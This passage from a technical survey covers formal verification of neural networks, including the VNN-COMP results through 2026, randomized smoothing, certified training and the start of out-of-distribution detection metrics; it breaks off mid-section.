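The two Greek letters in α,β-CROWN, the most successful verifier so far, stand for two improvements. The first concerns the lower line, which verifiers need when a neuron adds to *f*. Any line α*z* with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU, and the best slope depends on the rest of the network. The program adjusts α for each uncertain neuron by gradient ascent until the final bound stops rising. Every permitted α gives a valid bound, so the result is still correct, though looser, if the program stops early.

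The second improvement combines linear bounds with splitting. If the verifier splits the uncertain neuron above, *f* = 2x₂ when *z* is positive and *f* = x₁ + x₂ when it is negative. Both are at least 0.2, so these two cases are enough to prove the exact minimum. In larger networks, the condition on *z* helps tighten the bound, and β is the multiplier that brings this condition into the calculation. The verifier can then bound many cases at once on a graphics processor, without calling a slower general-purpose solver for each.

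### The ACAS Xu benchmark

The best-known test problem uses aircraft data rather than images. It consists of 45 small neural networks that choose turn advisories for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs describing the positions and speeds of two aircraft, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs, one score per advisory. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

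Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks in 2017. The first requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The contest checks four properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. In the original work, the running time per problem ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

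The 2026 contest allowed 116 seconds per ACAS Xu problem, and three verifiers solved all 186. One of them proved each of the first 46 in under three seconds. Faster hardware explains some of the speedup since 2017, but it can hardly explain a drop from days to seconds. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which makes them unusually well suited to input splitting, so this progress does not carry over directly to networks that process images.

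### The competition since 2020

VNN-COMP grew out of a 2019 symposium, according to its website. The first edition, in 2020, had no overall ranking. From 2021 the organisers ran every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost, using common file formats. Twelve teams took part in 2021, eleven in 2022, seven in 2023 and eight in 2024. α,β-CROWN, whose developers are now mostly at the University of Illinois, finished first in all four years.

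Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, and seven were ranked after one withdrew during the evaluation (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of NeuralSAT from George Mason University and PyRAT from the French research institute CEA List.

The results for July 2026 are in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They rank thirteen tools but mention eleven teams, because Vanderbilt and Stony Brook universities entered two tools each. The participants vote on the benchmarks, and those with support from at least half of them form the regular track. This is how the tools did on its 3,373 problems:

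| Place | Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Problems solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
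| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

A large part of the competition is now easy for the leading tools. SuperSimple, a baseline written by Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, runs a standard attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if these fail. It never splits a problem into subproblems, yet it solved 46% of the problems. α,β-CROWN solved 94%, including every problem in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks.

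### Scoring and wrong answers

A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers divide each tool's total on a benchmark by the highest total on that benchmark and multiply by 100, so a benchmark with 18 problems counts as much as one with 1,080.

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a tool's score only if more than about 94% of its guesses are right. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, NeuralSAT answered 963 of 1,080 problems correctly and 86 wrongly. Its points came to 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270, and it scored 0 on the benchmark. Another tool, Agate, gave 955 wrong answers, largely because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples.

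For most problems, the organisers don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a violation, the tool reporting the violation must supply an input that breaks the property, and the organisers run the network on it. An incorrect proof is not penalised if nobody finds a counterexample. This probably happened on the vision transformer benchmark, where ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, α,β-CROWN reported 123, and nobody found a violation. The benchmark's designers had already removed most of the problems with findable counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT solved under a quarter of the problems on a benchmark of ordinary CIFAR-100 classifiers and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so a bug is the more likely explanation for its 200 proofs. Without ACT's result on the vision transformers, both leaders would score higher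 and keep their places.

Two benchmarks are designed to address this weakness. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles with known answers into networks. SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where standard attacks rarely find them, and α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer on this benchmark. Not all entrants aim for proof. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and searches for the extremes, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". It still earned full marks on two benchmarks.

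Rounding creates a subtler problem, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers round numbers. In 2026 the organisers stopped accepting counterexamples whose inputs lay slightly outside the permitted set. If a counterexample's input is valid but the reference software puts the output on the safe side of the limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it keeps its 10 points, but the organisers no longer penalise a rival that proved the property. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) defines the property on the C program that implements the network, including its rounding. Its 912 test cases include networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

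### Vibecheck

Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was new to the contest. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using mostly the Opus 4.8 model. The name refers to vibe coding, in which a person describes what a program should do and a language model writes it. Vibecheck finished 465 points ahead of PyRAT and also came second in the extended track, which holds the less popular benchmarks. nnenum, an older verifier from the same laboratory, came eleventh.

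The result is good evidence that an expert with a coding agent can now build a near-leading verifier in a couple of months, but weaker evidence that the agent contributed new ideas. Vibecheck's makers list established techniques, including α-CROWN-style slopes, and describe only its splitting solver as "maybe new". Bak also knew the subject unusually well. He wrote nnenum, has co-authored the contest's reports since 2021 and proposed several of its benchmarks, so the ranking can't show how a beginner would do with the same agent.

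Vibecheck also did well on a benchmark new in 2026. This matters because its results on the regular benchmarks might be inflated, since most of those date from 2024 or earlier and any team can tune its settings to them. Kaulen built the new benchmark from networks trained to be easy to verify and included some problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds each. Of the benchmark's 60 problems, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

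The verifier gave no wrong answers, even on the two benchmarks designed to catch errors, which is reassuring but does not establish that its code is free of bugs. Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of having verifiers output proofs that a separate program can check. It would then matter much less whether a person or a language model had written the verifier.

### What the networks are for

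Verification in this competition is no longer mainly about image classifiers. The breakdown below groups the 30 benchmarks of 2026 by what their networks do. A few assignments are judgement calls. For example, a digit classifier joined to a network that distorts its input counts here as an image classifier.

| What the networks do | Benchmarks | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Classify images | 9 | 1,075 |
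| Detect objects in images | 3 | 117 |
| Generate images | 1 | 21 |
| Control or guide aircraft, cars and other machines | 7 | 488 |
| Predict power-grid settings | 1 | 69 |
| Classify sentences | 1 | 1,080 |
| Classify malware | 1 | 150 |
| Other uses (aircraft maintenance, computer systems, a multimodal model) | 3 | 306 |
| Test the verifiers themselves | 4 | 312 |

Image classifiers are still the largest group, with nearly a third of the benchmarks. But control benchmarks are nearly as common, and the properties they cover tend to be more useful. In a control benchmark, the verifier may check whether a learned controller keeps a drone stable throughout a region of positions and speeds, which an engineer would want to know before flying it. In the power-grid benchmark, a network predicts how much each generator should produce, and the verifier bounds how far any of its predictions can violate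 the physical limits of generators and lines.

These benchmarks examine a network once, from input to output. A controller in a real machine acts repeatedly, and each action changes its next input. A companion contest within ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools for verifying physical systems, covers this harder case. Five tools took part in 2025 and four in 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) does not rank the tools because it aims to survey what they can do.

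One of the 12 problems involves a car with neural cruise control. The car ahead brakes suddenly, and the verifier must show that the distance between them stays safe for the next five seconds, for all starting speeds and positions within a given range. All four tools proved this, the slowest in about three seconds. The tools fail on longer or less regular problems because the bounds loosen at every control step, and each step starts from the previous step's looser bounds. No tool has yet solved a spacecraft-docking problem over 40 seconds, even though the simulated flights look stable.

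The companion contest uses networks of at most about a thousand neurons. It reused the 2025 problems, and the returning tools solved essentially the same ones as before, some of them faster. The effort is steady but small, and it does not suggest that many researchers moved from image classifiers to controllers.

### How large a network can be

The largest network in the 2026 contest, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,270 times as many. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion.

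The comparison with VGG-16 overstates how close verification is to handling language models, because difficulty depends less on a network's size than on how many of its neurons are uncertain and which operations it uses. In some of the VGG-16 problems, the attacker may change only a single pixel. The contest's vision transformers are a better guide, because language models are transformers too. These networks have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. Even so, with each colour value allowed to move by one step out of 255 and a limit of 100 seconds, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties. Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many parameters as the larger of these networks.

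Transformers are harder to bound partly because they multiply uncertain quantities by each other, while an ordinary layer multiplies them by fixed weights. Memory also limits verification. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* proposes cutting a network into parts and verifying each under assumptions about what the previous part can output. This reduces the memory needed at any one time, but the method must find assumptions tight enough for the last part to prove the property.

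More computing power would not settle what to prove about a language model. The sentence-classification benchmark shows the difficulty on a small scale. It uses sentences such as questions asking a chatbot whether it is human, along with paraphrased and misspelled versions. A pretrained language model turns each version into a list of numbers. Verifiers must then prove that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a box drawn around all the versions of a sentence. The proof covers that classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, but does not cover the language model that produced the numbers or any paraphrase that falls outside the box. The benchmark's designers suggest using such classifiers as verified filters in front of larger systems, which is a more modest goal than verifying the larger systems.

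### A settled field

The competition ranked seven tools in 2025 and thirteen in 2026, but only three of the six additional tools came from new teams. All seven tools from 2025 returned, two of the additions came from laboratories that already had an entry, and one was the organisers' baseline. The new teams finished seventh, tenth and last. Several established groups have left since 2021, when tools from ETH Zurich, Imperial College London and Oxford competed. Organisers of the 2026 edition helped to build NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and Vibecheck, which make up much of the current field.

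Even with those reservations, the contest's record is consistent with a field that has stabilized. Participation fell from eleven teams in 2022 to seven in 2023, then returned to eleven by 2026, and the groups that stayed expanded from image classifiers to controllers, power grids and text. Only a small part of the work has moved to language models so far. A September 2026 preprint from NeuralSAT's developers covers verifying large GPT models, but the contest networks whose sizes Ladner and colleagues report are all far smaller than a current chatbot. Language models have had a more immediate effect through writing code, since one wrote most of the second-best verifier of 2026.

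## Randomized smoothing and certified training

A verifier works on an already trained network and often runs out of time if the network is large. Researchers get around this with randomized smoothing, which treats the network as a black box and derives a guarantee from how its answers vary under random noise, or with certified training, which changes the training so that a verifier can prove more about the network. Smoothing works on large images and large networks, but its guarantees are for ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance. Certified training gives guarantees for ℓ∞, which limits the change to each colour value and is what most robustness research uses, but it has mostly worked on small images.

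### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The base classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label.

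Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues proposed the method and proved the first guarantee for it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest guarantee that the votes alone can support. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier returns the same label for every picture closer than

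R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

in ℓ2 distance. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, for example, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1, and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat" and 10% "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64, which is a distance of about 163 on the 0-to-255 scale. An attacker could change a single colour value by 163 steps, 100 values by 16 steps each, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about 3 steps each, and the smoothed classifier would still answer "cat".

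The formula contains nothing about the network's size or design. This is why smoothing reached ImageNet in 2019, when no other certified defence could.

### Where the radius comes from

The derivation is easiest with two classes. An attacker who adds a change δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how much the votes can differ between them.

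Cohen and colleagues look for the base classifier that would lose the most "cat" votes in such a shift, given that it had at least a share pA before. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, this worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and all the "dog" pictures on the side towards which the attacker moves. After the shift, its share of "cat" votes is

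Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, a change of length 0.3 reduces the flat-boundary classifier's share of votes for "cat" to Φ(1.28 − 0.6), or about 75%. A change of length R = 0.64 reduces it to Φ(0) = 50%, a tie. Any other base classifier with the same votes on the original image keeps at least as large a share after the same change, so "cat" wins for any change shorter than R. The formula for R can't be improved without knowing more about the network, because the flat-boundary classifier's answer flips just beyond R.

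### The price of the guarantee

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, label 100,000 fresh copies, and calculate a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. If 90,000 copies get the label "cat" and σ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius falls only from 0.64 to 0.63. They also set pB to 1 minus this bound, which is simple but makes the radius smaller than necessary when votes are spread over many classes. With the same σ, pA = 0.6 and pB = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the shortcut gives 0.13.

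Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test on 10,000 pictures may include about ten false certificates. The number of copies sampled also limits the radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, the certified radius is at most about 1.5σ with 100 copies, 2.5σ with 1,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000.

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. The full validation set of 50,000 pictures would have taken 64 days, and Cohen and colleagues certified 500. Classifying without a certificate is much faster, at 0.15 seconds for 100 noisy copies, but the smoothed classifier then abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit this, since a change slightly smaller than the certified radius R may bring two labels close to a tie and force an abstention.

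### Why ℓ∞ guarantees are weak

If an attacker changes each of *d* colour values by ε, the total ℓ2 length of the change is ε√*d*. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√*d*, as the survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) notes. For CIFAR-10, √*d* is about 55, so the radius of 0.64 covers an ℓ∞ change of about 3 steps out of 255. For ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, *d* is 150,528 and √*d* is about 388, so the same radius allows less than half a step per colour value, which rounds to no change in an ordinary digital picture. Covering the usual ImageNet ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1.

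A different kind of noise can't do much better. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, considered any noise that protects every possible base classifier in an ℓp ball of radius ε, with *p* above 2. They proved that on 99% of the colour values, the average squared noise must be at least proportional to

*d*^(1−2/p) · ε² · (1−γ)/γ²,

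where γ is the gap in votes between the top two labels. For ℓ∞ the exponent is 1, so the typical noise has to grow with ε√*d*. At 4/255 on ImageNet, ignoring the constants and the factor with γ, this is about 6 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) adds that Gaussian noise, the bell-curve kind, already has essentially the best possible dependence on *d*.

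These proofs cover only guarantees that hold for every base classifier, so a method that used more information about a particular network could avoid their limits. The limits may also matter less for large images, which tolerate more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Ideally, an image four times as wide and four times as tall has 16 pixels for each pixel in the small one. Averaging each group of 16 cuts the noise by a factor of 4, so σ and R could be four times as large. Since √*d* also grows by a factor of 4, the ℓ∞ radius would stay the same. Classifiers have fallen far short of this ideal on ImageNet.

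*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes a similar problem for ℓ2, based on a 2021 result that caps the radius at a multiple of 1/√*d* for any symmetric noise. But for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the cap stays at about 5σ at any image size, because the multiple depends on the length of the noise, which grows with √*d*.

### A denoiser in front of the classifier

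Smoothing needs a base classifier that can recognise very noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, which lowered accuracy. In 2020 Hadi Salman and colleagues instead cleaned each noisy copy with a denoiser before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Their denoisers were too weak, and certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 was only 33%.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Engineers train these models on mixtures of the form √α · picture + √(1−α) · noise, with α between 0 and 1. To use one for smoothing:

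1. Choose σ and find the training step at which (1−α)/α = σ². For σ = 0.5, α is 0.8.
2. Add the smoothing noise to the picture and multiply the result by √α, here about 0.89, so that it matches what the diffusion model met in training.
3. Run the denoiser once and classify the output.
4. Repeat for thousands of noisy copies and calculate the radius as before.

Diffusion models use colour values from −1 to 1, so the radius on the usual scale is half the calculated one. People generate a picture from nothing by running a diffusion model many times, removing a little noise at each step, but a single pass worked better here. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the extra steps add new noise and force the denoiser to invent detail, which in effect makes it do part of the classifying.

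The method took fewer than 15 lines of code and no training because it used two models that were already public, a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million parameters and 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet images. The table below compares its certified accuracy on ImageNet with that of earlier smoothing methods, using figures from Carlini and colleagues.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best earlier result | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 |
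|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.0% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37.0% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 29.0% | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19.0% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12.0% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

The 14-point gain at radius 0.5 is large, and that model still classified 82.8% of pictures correctly without an attack, compared with 67% for the 2019 model. Carlini and colleagues claim the best results for radii up to 2, but their own table has earlier methods slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. With 1,000 test pictures, gaps of one or two points could be chance, but the 10-point gap at radius 3 could not. Even at radius 3, where certified accuracy is 23.4%, the guarantee covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 2 steps per colour value.

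The large models also made certification slower. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture and report a time of 1.5 seconds per image, in batches of 32, on a data-centre graphics card. One certificate would therefore take about four hours, or about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds covers a whole batch.

### Smoothing since 2025

Recent work mostly refines the diffusion design. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) traces part of the lost accuracy to the denoiser's errors in estimating the noise, which make the denoised images differ systematically from those the classifier was trained on. It proposes training the classifier to withstand these errors, and reports higher certified ℓ2 accuracy than any earlier method on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

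*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests a denoiser that takes several guided steps, using the same diffusion model and classifier as Carlini and colleagues. This method had the best ordinary accuracy of those compared. Taking five votes per noisy copy instead of one raised certified accuracy, because voting pushes easy pictures further towards the right label, but it lowered ordinary accuracy. The test used only 250 pictures at each noise level, so small differences between the methods mean little.

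Another weakness is that the method uses the same σ for every picture. Raising σ can certify larger radii but lowers accuracy at small ones. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) aims to go beyond this fixed noise level, again with a diffusion denoiser. Choosing σ separately for each picture is hard because an attacker's change to the picture could alter the choice, while the 2019 theorem assumes σ is constant.

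Two other papers address computing time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to speed up certification, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes substitutes that need less computation but offer only marginal guarantees, which hold on average over inputs and not for each one. Such a guarantee is less useful to a safety engineer who has to vouch for one particular decision. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) aims to combine a certificate with resistance to practical attacks in a single image classifier.

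*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies randomized smoothing to a language model that detects attacks in network traffic. The smoothed detector resisted adversarial attacks up to 30 percentage points more often than its certificates guaranteed. The paper attributes this gap to using only 200 noisy copies of each input, which makes the bound conservative. Part of the gap arises because the certified figure counts every input, while the attack figure counts only those the detector classified correctly before the attack.

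### Building the bounds into the loss

Adversarial training estimates the worst loss inside the ball by running an attack, which can underestimate that loss if it misses the worst image. Certified training computes interval bounds on the network's scores over the whole ball and calculates the loss from the worst scores those bounds allow. This loss can be higher than the true worst loss but never lower.

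Suppose a network classifies cats and dogs, and for one cat picture the "cat" score is 3 points above the "dog" score. The loss is ln(1 + e^−3) ≈ 0.05. An attack finds a permitted change that reduces the margin to 1.4, for a loss of 0.22, and the true worst case is a margin of 1, for a loss of 0.31. But interval bounds are loose, and they may only establish that the margin is above −4. The certified loss is then ln(1 + e^4) ≈ 4.02, and training will change the weights substantially to reduce it, even though the true worst-case margin is positive and no attack on this picture can succeed.

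Certified training lowers ordinary accuracy mainly because interval bounds widen wherever a network computes something from quantities that partly cancel, and training penalises those computations whether or not they make the network vulnerable to attack. The resulting network is simpler and easier to verify, but less able to tell similar images apart.

The various methods differ mainly in how they soften this penalty:

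- Interval bound propagation (IBP), in the form that Sven Gowal and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts with the ordinary loss and shifts towards the certified loss while gradually enlarging the ball.
- SABR, from 2023, uses an attack to find a bad picture and calculates bounds only for a small box around it.
- MTL-IBP, from 2024, takes a weighted average of the certified loss and the loss under attack. In the example, a weight of 0.1 on the certified loss gives 0.1 × 4.02 + 0.9 × 0.22 ≈ 0.60.

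The training losses in SABR and MTL-IBP are no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low loss does not prove robustness. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN has to certify the network after training. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), every recent leading method relies on interval bounds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, find this surprising because tighter bounds exist.

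### The 2026 figures

Kaulen's benchmark for the 2026 verification competition uses six networks that he trained with MTL-IBP. Three are CNN-7s, the standard design in this field, and the other three are wider versions. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) describes a CNN-7 as five convolutional layers, which scan the picture with small filters, followed by two fully connected layers. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures per network. The first three columns of results below come from Ladner and colleagues, and the last is the certified accuracy plus the timeouts. TinyImageNet has 64 × 64 pictures in 200 classes.

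| Test pictures and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified accuracy if every timeout hid a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
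| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the wide CNN-7 has almost 6 points less certified accuracy than the ordinary one, but it could be the more robust of the two, because the verifier timed out on 14.33% of its images. Those 1,433 timeouts alone took about 400 hours of computing. Ladner and colleagues report 2,994 timeouts in 60,000 attempts and call verification a major bottleneck for the subfield.

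At 8/255 there are hardly any timeouts, and a perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by little more than one point, so the weakness is in the networks. The CNN-7 misclassifies more than 40% of unperturbed images, and its certified accuracy is less than half of 73.71%, the best uncertified robust accuracy at the same budget. Some of that gap may come from the leading uncertified models' larger networks and heavy use of extra training data.

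On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 2/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, so a smoothing certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers it. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues had already certified 65.5% of images at that radius, close to the CNN-7's 66.04%, using a fine-tuned classifier with 91.2% standard accuracy. Their classifier had learned from a much larger dataset, and their certificates are statistical. Certified training still gives an absolute proof and a classifier that runs only once per image.

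### How mature certification is

Certification has some marks of a mature subfield, including an exact theorem for smoothing, shared software and a yearly test of verifiers, but its testing practice is less mature. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers in certified training commonly choose their training settings using results on the test images, which inflates the scores. When Kaulen's team chose the settings on held-out training images instead, every method scored lower on CIFAR-10. They kept the common practice for their main results to allow comparison, so those figures are somewhat high. The figures in the table may be too, since Kaulen trained the networks with the same software.

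Researchers had also compared methods at a single setting each, though every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method across the whole range of this trade-off, with 300 training runs per method and test. At 2/255, tuning raised the ordinary accuracy of CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, by nearly 6 points. At 8/255, all the methods performed similarly, and plain IBP was still among the best when ordinary accuracy mattered more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large budgets has stalled, with only marginal gains since the first IBP methods. Methods did make real progress at small budgets.

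A more careful protocol takes a lot of computing power. Verifying the best SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours. A limit of 100 seconds per image cut this to 227 hours without changing the ranking. Kaulen and colleagues warn that such computing demands could limit this research to well-equipped groups, and they want researchers to aim for networks that take less computation to verify.

Academic groups in Europe wrote much of the recent work on certified training. Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich produced SABR and a 2025 benchmark. Kaulen and Holger Hoos work at RWTH Aachen, and Hoos also has a post in Leiden. Papers on certified training still appear at the main machine-learning conferences, including MTL-IBP at ICLR in 2024 and the ETH benchmark at ICML in 2025. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham co-wrote the early IBP work, the 2022 diffusion paper and the MTL-IBP paper. Other researchers, including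 Carlini, Tramèr and Zico Kolter, have turned to language models. Kolter co-authored both the 2019 smoothing theorem and the 2023 attack on chatbots by Zou and colleagues.

Certification research seems to have stabilized at a modest level. Ten of the papers discussed here date from June 2025 or later, and nearly all of them still concern image classifiers, though they mostly refine ideas from 2018 to 2024. Ten papers are too few to show whether yearly output has risen or fallen. Language-model research has absorbed part of the field, as the intrusion detector and the careers of several founders show. The problem those founders left, building a network that is both accurate and provably robust at 8/255, is still far from solved.

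## Out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to flag pictures that fit none of a classifier's labels, so that the system can decline to answer or ask a person. A classifier trained on cats and dogs has to label an aeroplane as one or the other, and may do so with high confidence. A certificate is of little use here, because it guarantees only that small changes to a picture will not alter its label. Researchers use the term semantic shift for a new kind of object, and covariate shift for a familiar kind of object that looks different, such as a blurred dog or a drawing of one.

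### How to grade a detector

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) set out the task of out-of-distribution detection and its tests. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the name. They paired the task with predicting when a classifier is wrong about an ordinary test image. For both tasks, a detector scores each image and flags those below a threshold.

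The usual measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar picture scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose three familiar pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.4. The familiar picture scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

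The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR@95) measures a detector's errors at one threshold. Many researchers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar pictures, then report the share of unfamiliar pictures it also accepts. Others count unfamiliar pictures as the positives and report the share of familiar pictures the detector flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The same detector can have a different FPR@95 under each convention, but its AUROC is the same under both.

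Neither measure accounts for how rare unfamiliar pictures are. If one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that accepts 95% of familiar pictures will raise about 50 false alarms for every unfamiliar picture it receives.

### Four ways to score a picture

Hendrycks and Gimpel used numbers that the classifier already computes. Its last layer gives each class a raw score *z*, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

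p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …).

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class. It is a poor measure of confidence in itself, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. But real digits usually scored higher, so the MSP separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, it separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested text and speech. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 80% for separating that text from tweets, but only 61% for separating it from blogs, which are written more like newspapers.

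In 2018 Kimin Lee and colleagues used the features instead, the list of numbers *e(x)* that the network computes just before the logits. Their detector records the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, and a matrix Σ describing how features vary around those averages. The score is

s(x) = −min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

which is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. With a single feature, this is the squared distance divided by the variance. A picture 2 units from the average therefore scores −1 if the variance is 4, but −16 if it is 0.25. A later method skips the averages and measures the distance to the nearest training pictures.

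The energy score, from 2020, returns to the logits but adds up their exponentials without dividing:

ln(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …).

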